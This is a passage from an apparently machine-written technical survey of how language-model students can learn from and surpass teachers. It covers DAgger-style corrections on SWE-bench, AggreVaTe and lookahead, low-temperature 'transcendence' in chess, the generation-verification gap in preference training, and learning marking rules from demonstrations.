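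Xu and colleagues' remedy is to weight the teacher's scores by whether the student's final answer is correct. Positive scores count for more when the answer is right, and negative scores count for more when it is wrong. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks by 3.5 points for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and by 2.4 points for one with 4 billion.

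Another common explanation for bad advice is that the student's mistakes produce text so unlike the teacher's own that the teacher can no longer act well. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested this with a 9-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. They found the turns where the untrained student differed most from the teacher, and let the teacher take over from there. The teacher finished 44% of household tasks against the student's 40%, 10% of shopping tasks against 6%, and 28% of science tasks against 19%. It could still act usefully in these situations, though the margins were modest and it failed most of the time.

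Its token scores had a different fault, which was that they didn't penalize delay. Taking another look around the room is reasonable on any given turn, and the score for each token doesn't reflect how few turns are left. The student trained on these scores ran out of turns in a third of its household and science tasks and in more than half of its shopping tasks, and a verifier would have given those attempts zero.

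Zhao and Yu then fine-tuned the teacher to give the scores it would have given if it had seen one of its own successful takeovers. With the new scores, the student's success on household tasks rose from 66% to 82%, above the 63% that the original teacher achieved on its own. But they chose the takeovers by checking whether several agreed or by asking a judge model. Either check is a verifier, so the gain over the teacher did not come from imitation alone.

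### Software agents that learn from corrections

Fixing bugs in real code is a good test of interactive imitation. The model searches files, edits them and runs commands, and an attempt can last 80 turns or more. An early mistake can waste all the turns that follow. Unit tests then check whether the fix works. Most studies report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student start each attempt, then switched to the teacher at a random turn between 0 and 30. They kept the attempts that passed the unit tests, removed any with long repetitive stretches, and trained the student only on the teacher's turns. Their larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the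 teacher. The corrections came from a pool of 2,308 training tasks.

| Data added to the 32B student | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |

With about 2,000 examples in each case, a student trained on the even mixture of corrections and demonstrations resolved 23 more issues than one trained on demonstrations alone. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of issues from the same benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter student taught by a 32-billion-parameter open model improved from 13.3% to 17%.

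The student's own turns were poor training material. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32B student on its turns as well as the teacher's, it resolved only 31.8%, so nearly all the gain disappeared. Training it on its own successful attempts, with no teacher, made it considerably worse. We can infer little from this single round of rejection sampling about reinforcement that draws fresh attempts and learns from failures, but it does show that passing the tests is an incomplete measure of quality. Some successful attempts contained long loops of reading the same files, and leaving such attempts in the correction data lowered the 32B student's score by 3.6 points.

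In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison that included reinforcement. Their students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion. They trained on tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection of GitHub issues, and tested on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks and the 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that would run on their system.

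In the DAgger-style method, a random draw decided at each turn whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher supplied the training label either way. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. In a variant, the student took up to 40 turns and the teacher then finished the attempt. These two methods and on-policy distillation each used five rounds of 512 attempts. For SFT, the teacher attempted each of 2,338 tasks once, and the student trained on the 684 attempts that passed the tests. For GRPO, the student went through 293 moderately difficult tasks three times, making eight attempts at each task every time, for about 7,000 attempts. All the methods ran on four A100 processors.

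| Training | 4B, held-out SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench | 8B, held-out SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style students scored highest in every column. On SWE-bench, they beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. With 466 issues, each success rate has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the order is the same for both models.

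Li and colleagues also measured how much the 4B students diverged from the teacher in attempts the students wrote themselves. During training, the SFT student's reverse KL divergence per token fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126, while the DAgger-style student's stayed near 0.10. This is what one would expect if cloning leaves the student without guidance in situations it reaches itself, and interaction with the teacher provides that guidance.

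However, much of the improvement, including most of SFT's gain, came from learning to finish and submit a patch. The untrained 4B model submitted one on only 52% of issues, and SFT raised this to 98%. The DAgger-style student also wrote better patches, with 28% of those it submitted correct, compared with 21% for the untrained model, 23% for the SFT model and 24% for the on-policy distillation student.

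GRPO's poor result is weak evidence against reinforcement. The training started from models that rarely succeeded, and a group of eight failures provides no learning signal. The run was also short, at about thirty batches of 32 tasks. Afterward, the 4B model still submitted a patch on only 53% of issues. Reinforcement usually follows imitation, but Li and colleagues did not try GRPO on a student that had already learned from the teacher to submit patches.

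*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a comparison in that order, on questions that require searching several Wikipedia passages. Both methods started from the same 3-billion-parameter clone. Adding single-turn corrections from a much larger teacher brought it to 50.4% accuracy, at a cost equivalent to 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, including the teacher's fees. Reinforcement with GRPO also passed 50.4%, but took 1.67 hours, more than four times the cost. The comparison stops at that accuracy, so it does not show which method would have gone further.

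The same study found that corrections can be short. On a set of command-line tasks, a student trained with three turns of teacher help per attempt scored 5.4 points higher than the best student trained on full demonstrations, with 83% less spending on the teacher. On the household tasks, corrections had no clear advantage over collecting more demonstrations.

### What the demonstrator has to provide

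All of these methods need a demonstrator who can deal with situations that someone else created, which people often find difficult. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that repeatedly switching control between a person and a policy can make the system oscillate, which makes it hard for the person to give good corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take control and when to hand it back. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes another variant called ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help only when a situation is unfamiliar or the robot seems likely to fail. This saves the person's time but relies on the robot to detect these cases.

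A learner can query a teacher model at any time, but the model's owner might not reveal its token probabilities. Without them, on-policy distillation in the form above is impossible. DAgger still works because it needs only the teacher's text.

When a suitable demonstrator is available, the learner can ask it what to do in the situations the learner will meet and train on the answers, so its mistakes no longer take it beyond the training data. The learner is still trained to do what the demonstrator would do. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the teacher solved 29% of the training tasks, and the best student solved 19% of the held-out tasks from the same collection. More rounds of DAgger might close that gap. But on a task where the teacher reliably goes wrong, each new label would teach the student the same mistake.

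## Why imitation usually stops at the demonstrator, and two ways past

A perfect copy of a demonstrator scores exactly what the demonstrator scores. The argument has three steps:

1. In every situation, a perfect copy gives each action the same probability as the demonstrator does. It therefore produces every possible attempt with the same probability too.
2. Expected reward depends only on how probable each attempt is and how much reward it earns.
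3. So the copy's expected reward equals the demonstrator's.

If the demonstrator solves 80 of 100 problems, a perfect copy also averages 80. This follows from the premises, so a learner can beat its demonstrator only where one of them fails.

### Where the premises fail

The first step assumes that the copy and the demonstrator work under the same conditions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that a trained policy can run on problems far larger than the demonstrator could practically handle. Suppose the demonstrator is a slow program that finds the best delivery route for 20 stops but runs out of time on 2,000. A network trained on its short routes may still produce a usable route for 2,000. If so, it outperforms the program at that size because the program has no answer, though it still can't do better on 20 stops.

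The demonstrator may also be a group of people. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when several demonstrators each answer an equal share of every kind of problem, a perfect copy scores their average. If three solvers get 60, 70 and 80 problems right, the copy gets 70, while a copy of the best solver alone would get 80.

The result changes if people mostly answer the problems they are good at. Suppose solver A gets 90% of algebra problems right and 30% of geometry problems, and solver B the reverse. On an even mixture, each scores 60%. If each of them writes 80% of the solutions in their own subject, a perfect copy gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% in both subjects. In general, the copy of two demonstrators scores their average plus

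$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]$$

where r is each one's success rate on problem x and g is the share of solutions to x that each one wrote. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove that this expectation must be positive for the copy to beat both. Here it is 0.36, and half of that accounts for the rise from 60% to 78%. But 78% is also what the two solvers score together when they divide the work this way, so the copy beats each member of the group and only matches the group.

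The remaining premise is that the copy is perfect. Real copies are imperfect, and compounding errors usually make them worse than the demonstrator, but some of their departures from the demonstrator are improvements.

### Averaging out mistakes

A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities a language model samples from when it writes. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the model pick its most probable option nearly every time.

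Suppose a model trained to imitate many chess players gives the best move in some position a probability of 40% and three different blunders 20% each. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays the best move 57% of the time, and at 0.1 it plays it 99.7% of the time, even if no single player was that reliable. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their errors are divided among three blunders.

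Zhang and colleagues tested this with models of 50 million parameters, trained on text records of human games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of a record and were given neither a board nor the rules. For each model, the researchers left out games by players above a certain rating, then rated the model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at roughly 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Both models surpassed the best players in their training data only at low temperatures. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its best players at any temperature.

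The gains came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning to compare the weakest model's moves at temperatures of 1 and 0.001. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

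Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature also improves on a single demonstrator who usually acts optimally and otherwise picks an action at random, as long as the right action is more common than any particular wrong one.

Shared errors break that condition. Suppose 40 of 100 solvers get a problem right. If the other 60 give thirty different wrong answers, two solvers to each, the right answer wins the vote easily. If all 60 drop the same minus sign, the wrong answer wins, and lowering the temperature takes the clone from 40% right to almost never right. (With long solutions there is a further complication, because a low temperature favours the most common next token, which need not lead to the most common final answer.)

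Abreu and colleagues show how well the method works when errors are independent. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew the right answer to only 20% of the questions about invented people and places and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small language model trained on the experts' writing, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always picked its most probable token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to 20%. But the researchers note that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it.

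This could be why the third chess model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 dataset were indeed less varied than those in the other two. Three datasets are too few to establish this explanation, but it agrees with the theory.

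Averaging can therefore beat the demonstrators without a verifier, sometimes by a wide margin, but it selects from what they already tend to do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert.

### Acting on the demonstrator's values

The other way past the demonstrator is to stop copying its actions and ask what they lead to. As before, let Q^D(s, a) be the expected remaining reward if the demonstrator takes over after action a in situation s. V^D(s) is the same quantity when the demonstrator chooses that action too. For any policy π,

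$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_D) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(Q^D_h(s_h,a_h) - V^D_h(s_h)\big)\Big]$$

This is the performance difference lemma. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) credits it to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. The proof uses the handover argument from the DAgger bound in the previous section, but sums the exact average change at each step, Q^D − V^D, instead of capping each loss at μ.

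If the learner always chooses the action with the highest Q^D, every term in the sum is zero or more, because V^D is the average of Q^D over the actions the demonstrator might take, and the highest value can't be below the average. So the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator, and strictly better if it ever reaches a situation where some action has a higher value than the demonstrator's choice.

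The ceiling argument doesn't apply to this learner, because estimating Q^D requires scores for finished attempts, which the recorded actions do not contain. The method falls between imitation and reinforcement because it relies on the demonstrator to play competently after each action and uses the verifier's scores to decide whether to change that action. The guarantee also assumes exact values, which a learned value function will not provide.

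Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm, AggreVaTe (short for "aggregate values to imitate"). It works in rounds:

1. The learner starts an attempt and acts until a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries some action there, which may be random.
3. The demonstrator takes over and finishes, and the developer records the outcome.
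4. The developer adds the result to all the earlier ones and retrains the learner to choose actions that led to good outcomes.

Unlike AggreVaTe, DAgger counts every disagreement with the demonstrator equally. Suppose a demonstrator whose car has gone off a cliff holds the wheel straight. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately will then agree with the demonstrator on nearly every later step. DAgger may count this as good imitation, whereas AggreVaTe penalizes the crash.

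AggreVaTe can need more attempts than DAgger because it may take a whole attempt to learn about one action, while DAgger gets a label for every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with simple imitation first and then using AggreVaTe to refine the result.

AggreVaTe can also mislead a learner that is less skilled than the demonstrator. Suppose a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer road lead to the same destination. The demonstrator can drive the short road, so Q^D favours it. A learner that can't will still take the short road and eventually fall off, even though it could have managed the long one. Ross and Bagnell's second algorithm swaps the roles, so that attempts start from situations typical of the demonstrator and the learner finishes them. The scores therefore measure what the learner itself can achieve, and the method becomes a form of reinforcement learning.

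Not every round improves the policy, either. Cheng and Boots give a two-step problem in which the best setting of the policy's single parameter is 0, but AggreVaTe moves it from 1 to 10, then 55, then 220. Keeping the best policy from all the rounds limits the damage. They also show that regularisation (modifications that make training more stable) can make the sequence settle.

When the demonstrator's values are good, the learner needs far less exploration. In a maze with 20 left-or-right turns and one exit, a learner guessing blindly would need about half a million attempts on average, even if it never repeated a route. With accurate values, it needs to compare only two options at each turn. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, prove that the saving can be exponential, as in this maze. They also adapted AggreVaTe to neural networks, and in some of their experiments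 the learner surpassed a suboptimal demonstrator.

### When one change is not enough

AggreVaTe evaluates each action assuming that the demonstrator will take every later action. It can therefore miss a good plan that the demonstrator would not know how to finish.

Suppose the solver starts a certain type of geometry problem by using coordinates. The learner could instead start by using similar triangles or adding a circle to the diagram. The circle helps only if the next step is inversion, a transformation the solver never thinks of using.

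| Opening moves, after which the solver finishes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Coordinates (the solver's own choice) | 60% |
| Similar triangles | 80% |
| Circle | 30% |
| Circle, then inversion | 95% |

At the first move, the values Q^D are 60%, 80% and 30%. The learner chooses similar triangles and, if no later change helps, ends up at 80%. This is a gain over the solver, and the lemma guaranteed no loss. But the best plan starts with the 30% move.

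A learner that compares pairs of moves finds the 95% plan immediately. A learner that repeats the improvement using its own values instead of the demonstrator's also finds it, provided it has learned what to do after drawing the circle. Inversion is clearly the better move at that point, and once the learner would choose it, the circle's value rises from 30% to 95%. A second round of improvement then selects the circle. AggreVaTe keeps using the demonstrator's values, so it never takes this second step.

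*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) makes the number of steps adjustable and calls it k. The learner maximises the reward over its next k steps plus the demonstrator's value for the situation it ends in. With k = 1 this is AggreVaTe, and when k covers the whole attempt it is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the geometry problem, k = 2 is enough.

Their analysis uses a discount factor γ, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. Suppose the value estimate is within ε of the best achievable value in every situation. In the worst case, one-step improvement falls short of the best policy by an amount of order γε/(1−γ). Looking k steps ahead reduces this to order γ^k ε/(1−γ^k). With γ = 0.99, ε is multiplied by 99 for one step, by 9.5 for ten steps and by 1.5 for fifty. A longer lookahead also makes training harder, because the scores become noisier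 and each one depends on more actions.

Sun and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks, with a value function learned only from recordings of a trained demonstrator. On four tasks with continuous actions, including a hopping robot and a swimming one, the policy learned very little with k = 1 and needed a k of about 20% to 30% of the full horizon to perform well. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, k = 50 and k = 100 on a 200-step horizon clearly beat standard reinforcement learning without the demonstrator's values. On Mountain Car, a simpler task, k = 1 did well on average. These results don't separate the effect of a short lookahead from the effect of bad value estimates, which were likely in situations the recordings seldom covered.

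Full reinforcement lets the learner adopt the two-move plan, but the learner still has to find it. Suppose the learner starts as a clone that draws the circle in 1% of attempts and follows it with inversion in 1% of those. It will try the whole plan once in 10,000 attempts. Attempts that start with the circle succeed 30.65% of the time, compared with the 60% the learner gets from coordinates, so early training makes the circle rarer. The circle becomes the best opening only when the learner follows it with inversion more than 77% of the time. Without some search or a reason to explore, reinforcement may well stop at 80% too.

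### Who should finish the attempt

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) presents LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), an algorithm in which the learner starts each attempt and tries an action. The demonstrator then finishes the attempt with probability β, and otherwise the learner does. If the demonstrator finished every attempt, the learner could overlook plans that only the learner could carry out, but without those demonstrator finishes it would get no help from the demonstrator.

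Suppose the learner has learned inversion from other problems and always uses it after drawing a circle. With β = 1, the circle still looks like a 30% move. With β = 0.5, its average is 62.5%, which is better than the solver's own opening but worse than similar triangles. The circle beats similar triangles only when β is below about 0.23.

Chang and colleagues tried the choices on dependency parsing, which means working out which other word each word in a sentence depends on. They scored each trial using sentences that people had already annotated. They used three demonstrators: one always made the best available choice, one made the right choice when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise, and one always chose arbitrarily. The table gives the percentage of words the trained learner attached correctly.

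| Demonstrator | Demonstrator finishes | Mixture (β = 0.5) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The demonstrator doesn't affect the last column, so the 0.7-point spread there roughly indicates chance variation. Compared with that spread, the mixture has a large advantage over the other two methods when the demonstrator is suboptimal, and it loses almost nothing when the demonstrator is optimal. The mixture reached 89.4% even with a demonstrator that acted arbitrarily, though the annotated sentences supplied the right answers throughout.

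LOLS guarantees that the learner either improves substantially on the demonstrator or does about as well and ends up close to a local optimum, a policy that no single change of decision would improve. In the geometry problem, using similar triangles can be a local optimum, because switching to the circle makes the result worse if the learner then continues as the solver does. Chang and colleagues prove that, for algorithms that change one decision at a time, the number of updates needed to reach even a local optimum can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

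### Learning from several demonstrators

With several demonstrators, the learner can use whichever is best in each situation. Suppose solver A sets up 90% of problems correctly but gets the algebra right half the time, while solver B sets up half of them correctly and gets the algebra right 90% of the time. Each solves 45% of problems alone. If A sets up each problem and B does the algebra, they solve 81%.

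Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, find such combinations by taking the highest of the demonstrators' values in each situation:

$$f^{\max}(s) = \max_k V^k(s)$$

The learner then chooses the action with the best combination of immediate reward and f^max in the next situation. In the example, A's set-up gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and B's gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, so the learner chooses A's and then follows B. If the values are exact, the learner again does at least as well as every demonstrator from every starting point, by the performance difference lemma. With one demonstrator, the rule reduces to one-step improvement.

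The MAMBA algorithm learns each demonstrator's value function from attempts that the learner starts and that demonstrator finishes. Raising the setting λ from 0 to 1 shifts it gradually from one-step improvement to full reinforcement learning. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the learner scored well above its single demonstrator with λ = 0, but below the maximum. It scored higher with λ = 0.9 and lowest with λ = 0.5, so a compromise between the two methods isn't automatically better than either one.

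Adding weaker demonstrators often sped up learning in three other simulated control tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained MAMBA with the best demonstrator alone and then with the best two, four or eight, so each addition was worse overall than the ones already there. The benefit was smaller in the more complex tasks, where spreading the same number of attempts over more value functions made each estimate less accurate.

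MAMBA still relies on the best demonstrator in situations where all of them are poor. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) address this in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* by adding the learner to the set of demonstrators. Early in training, a demonstrator usually has the highest estimated value, and the learner improves on that. Wherever the learner has become better than all the demonstrators, it improves on its own value instead. As this happens in more situations, training shifts from imitation to reinforcement, and the demonstrators' ability no longer limits how good the learner can become.

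## When judging an answer is easier to learn than producing it

To improve on a demonstrator's choices rather than copy them, a learner needs scores for its finished attempts. Summarising has no answer key or unit tests, so developers train a reward model on human judgements to provide the scores. Those judgements could instead train the learner directly, so training a reward model first is worthwhile only if judging a summary is in some way easier than writing one.

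Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. They use the name for at least three things: how much less work checking takes, how many fewer examples a judge needs, and how much a model gains by filtering its own answers.

### Three meanings of the gap

The computational gap arises because checking an answer can take far fewer steps than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a filled grid is trivial. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to chains of deduction. If an argument has ten steps and five plausible moves at each, a solver has nearly ten million chains to choose from, while a checker has ten steps to inspect. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most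 computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

The statistical gap is the difference in how many examples judging and producing require. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a maze. A judge only has to learn that good routes reach the exit without going through a wall, and a few varied routes can teach it that. A learner that copies directions needs examples covering every cell. Suppose the maze has 400 cells, with four possible directions in each and the exit in an unknown cell. There are 4^400 policies but only 400 possible exits. In the bound for cloning given earlier, the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 555 for the policies and 6 for the exits. Once a learner knows the exit, finding a route takes computation but no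 more examples.

The measured gap is the gain when a model filters its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a policy π and a verifier v as

$$\text{gap}(\pi, v) = J(\pi_v) - J(\pi)$$

where π_v is the policy after v's scores have reweighted its answers, for instance by removing every answer that v rejects. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time, and when it judges its own answers it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are then right 64% of the time, so the gap is 24 points. Song and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement, here 60 points, to get a relative gap of 40%. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however quickly a computer program could have checked them.

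### Why train a judge on the same data?

Suppose a developer has pairs of summaries and knows which summary in each pair people preferred. In offline training, the learner trains only on these pairs, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the other. In online training, the developer first fits a reward model to the pairs. The learner then writes new summaries, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly.

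Online training usually gives better results, and Swamy and colleagues ask why. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it was trained on. The new summaries add none either, because only the reward model scores them. (An exact checker doesn't raise this puzzle. Running unit tests on a new program reveals something that was not in the training data.)

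The puzzle gets sharper when we work through the mathematics. Both methods commonly assume that each summary has a reward r and that people prefer A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If people prefer summary A to summary B 80% of the time, then e^r(A) must be four times e^r(B). When a policy is trained by reinforcement on the reward r, with a bonus for keeping its answers varied, the best policy gives each summary a probability proportional to e^r, so it writes A four times as often as B.

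The offline method skips the reward model and uses the learner's own log-probability as the reward, r = log π. Fitting the same 80% preference again makes A four times as likely as B, so training a separate reward model first made no difference here.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of reward functions and each stage of training finds its exact optimum. The result doesn't depend on how many pairs there are or what they cover. In a second version, which includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, reinforcement gives the same policy as DPO.

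### Searching only the policies that suit a simple judge

At least one of those conditions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues suggest it is the assumption that all reward functions are equally easy to learn. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. If the rule for a good summary is simpler than the procedure for writing one, a reward model can learn it from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement then finds a policy that is optimal for that rule.

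Together, the two stages search only the policies that are optimal for some simple judge. In the maze, that means 400 policies, whereas offline training has to search all 4^400. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the final stage loses nothing, reinforcement is equivalent to fitting the preferences directly over this smaller set of policies. They know of no more convenient way to restrict the search than to train the judge and then the learner.

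A reward function and its optimal policy contain the same information, since each can be computed from the other, but computing the policy from the reward requires planning, while recovering the reward from the policy only requires taking logarithms. The probability that the policy gives a summary's first word has to reflect how well every possible continuation could turn out, which makes it more like a value function than a reward. A learner trained offline therefore has to infer the results of planning from the pairs.

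Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on a standard summarisation task with Pythia language models, using GPT-4o to judge the results. They used DPO for both online and offline training to keep the comparison clean. In the online version, the learner wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new training pair. Online training produced better summaries than offline training when both started from the same fine-tuned model and took the same number of training steps. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline training, with no new human judgements.

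They also tested some competing explanations. Nearly tripling the online training set by adding prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from having more examples. An online round still improved on offline training when one model had written every summary in the data, which is evidence against the explanation that reward models simply make better use of varied data.

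Other measurements suggest that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the learner picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model of the learner's size. Reward models that scored a whole summary also predicted held-out preferences better than models that had to build the score from each token's probability, although both kinds started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same pairs.

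The explanation also predicts where online training should stop helping. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases.

- They cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one required hardly any planning. An online round improved the win rate over offline training by about 1 percentage point.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. A judge would need to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it out. Online training gave no improvement, although further offline training raised the score slightly, so there was room for one.

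With ordinary summaries and human preferences, online training led by about 10 to 12 points, whether it used the full set of pairs or a small fraction. That lead should eventually vanish with enough data, because the pairs would then determine the policy directly, but it showed no sign of vanishing at these dataset sizes.

The 10-point and 1-point figures aren't quite comparable, because the larger one comes from online training that began with the fine-tuned model, while the two special cases began after offline training. A round of online training from that later starting point still helped with ordinary summaries, so the change of task matters. But each special case changed more than the gap. Two-word summaries may leave less room to do well, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences for them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the reference summaries, so it may have been a poor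 judge. That fits the explanation, but it also fits the much weaker claim that a bad judge doesn't help.

All of these experiments compare online with offline preference training, and none compares a trained model with a demonstrator. They give a reason to expect a learned judge to make better use of fixed data, but they don't show whether the trained model can beat the people who wrote the original summaries. Training on preferences could in principle produce a model that does, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this an aesthetic gap and mention readers who can see the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but can't reproduce it.

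### Learning what counts as correct

Demonstrations alone can also teach a learner which answers to accept. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a maths problem may have millions of correct solutions, which differ in method, wording and punctuation. A model trained by imitation has to learn how one solver chooses among them, even though any of them would be marked correct.

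Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning requires the solver's policy to belong to a limited class. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the marking rule belongs to a limited class, and let the solver choose among correct answers in any way. The class of marking rules can be far smaller than the class of policies that satisfy them. Suppose a marking rule accepts ten answers to each of a hundred questions. More than 10^300 policies get full marks under that rule, even if we count only those that choose evenly among some of the accepted answers to each question.

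Cloning can fail in this setting. For example, answers to fraction questions might be marked by a strict rule that accepts only the simplified form or a lenient one that accepts any equivalent. If the strict rule is the true one and the solver always simplifies, both rules fit every demonstration. Cloning then considers all policies that would get full marks under either rule and picks the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. This policy copies the solver on the training questions, but on a new question it may give an unsimplified fraction, since the lenient rule allows that. Joshi and colleagues prove that if nearly all the test questions are new, such a clone can be wrong almost all the time, however many demonstrations it learns from.

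A real network would probably avoid this mistake and, after seeing ten thousand simplified fractions, simplify the next one. The failure depends on a policy class so flexible that the answer to one question has no bearing on the answer to the next.

Limiting the class doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Joshi and colleagues also consider a class with one policy per rule, which chooses evenly among the answers the rule accepts. Suppose a wrong rule accepts 100 answers to a question and the true rule accepts 101. The rules have only one answer in common, which the solver always gives. The wrong rule's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/100, compared with 1/101 for the true rule's policy. Cloning therefore selects the wrong rule's policy, which answers correctly 1% of the time.

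In both examples, one answer is right under every rule that fits the demonstrations, and a sensible learner would give that answer. Joshi and colleagues' algorithm generalises this idea to cases where no answer is safe under every rule:

1. Give every candidate rule a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the rules that accept each possible answer, and give the answer with the highest total.
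3. Look at the solver's answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the solver's answer but rejects the learner's.

If the solver is always right, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of candidate rules. This bound holds even though the learner gets no feedback on whether its own answers are right.

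The learner picked the answer whose accepting rules had the most total weight, so the rules that accept only the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the solver's. Step 3 removes the first group and step 4 doubles the weight of the second, so the total weight never rises above its starting value, |R|. Each mistake doubles the true rule's weight, so after M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed the total. With a million candidate rules, the learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes. A plain majority vote, without the doubling, can make nearly half a million mistakes.

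From a fixed set of demonstrations, the same approach gets within ε of the solver's accuracy with on the order of log|R|/ε examples, no matter how many correct answers each question has. Learning the marking rule can therefore give a better result than cloning, but Joshi and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee a better result than the solver's.

The guarantee also requires more demonstrations when the solver makes mistakes. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) considers a solver who chooses between two answers and is right slightly more than half the time. If the solver is right 52% of the time, it takes thousands of demonstrations to find out which answer the solver favours, but a learner that may submit both answers doesn't need to know. More generally, allowing two or more answers reduces the number of demonstrations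 from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants.

The learner in this example would always include the right answer in its two attempts, and so would beat a solver who is right 52% of the time. However, the solver gets only one attempt, and someone still has to pick the right answer from the learner's two. Chakraborty and Ma's guarantee, like the earlier one, is measured against the solver's accuracy.

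### Changing the cloning loss instead

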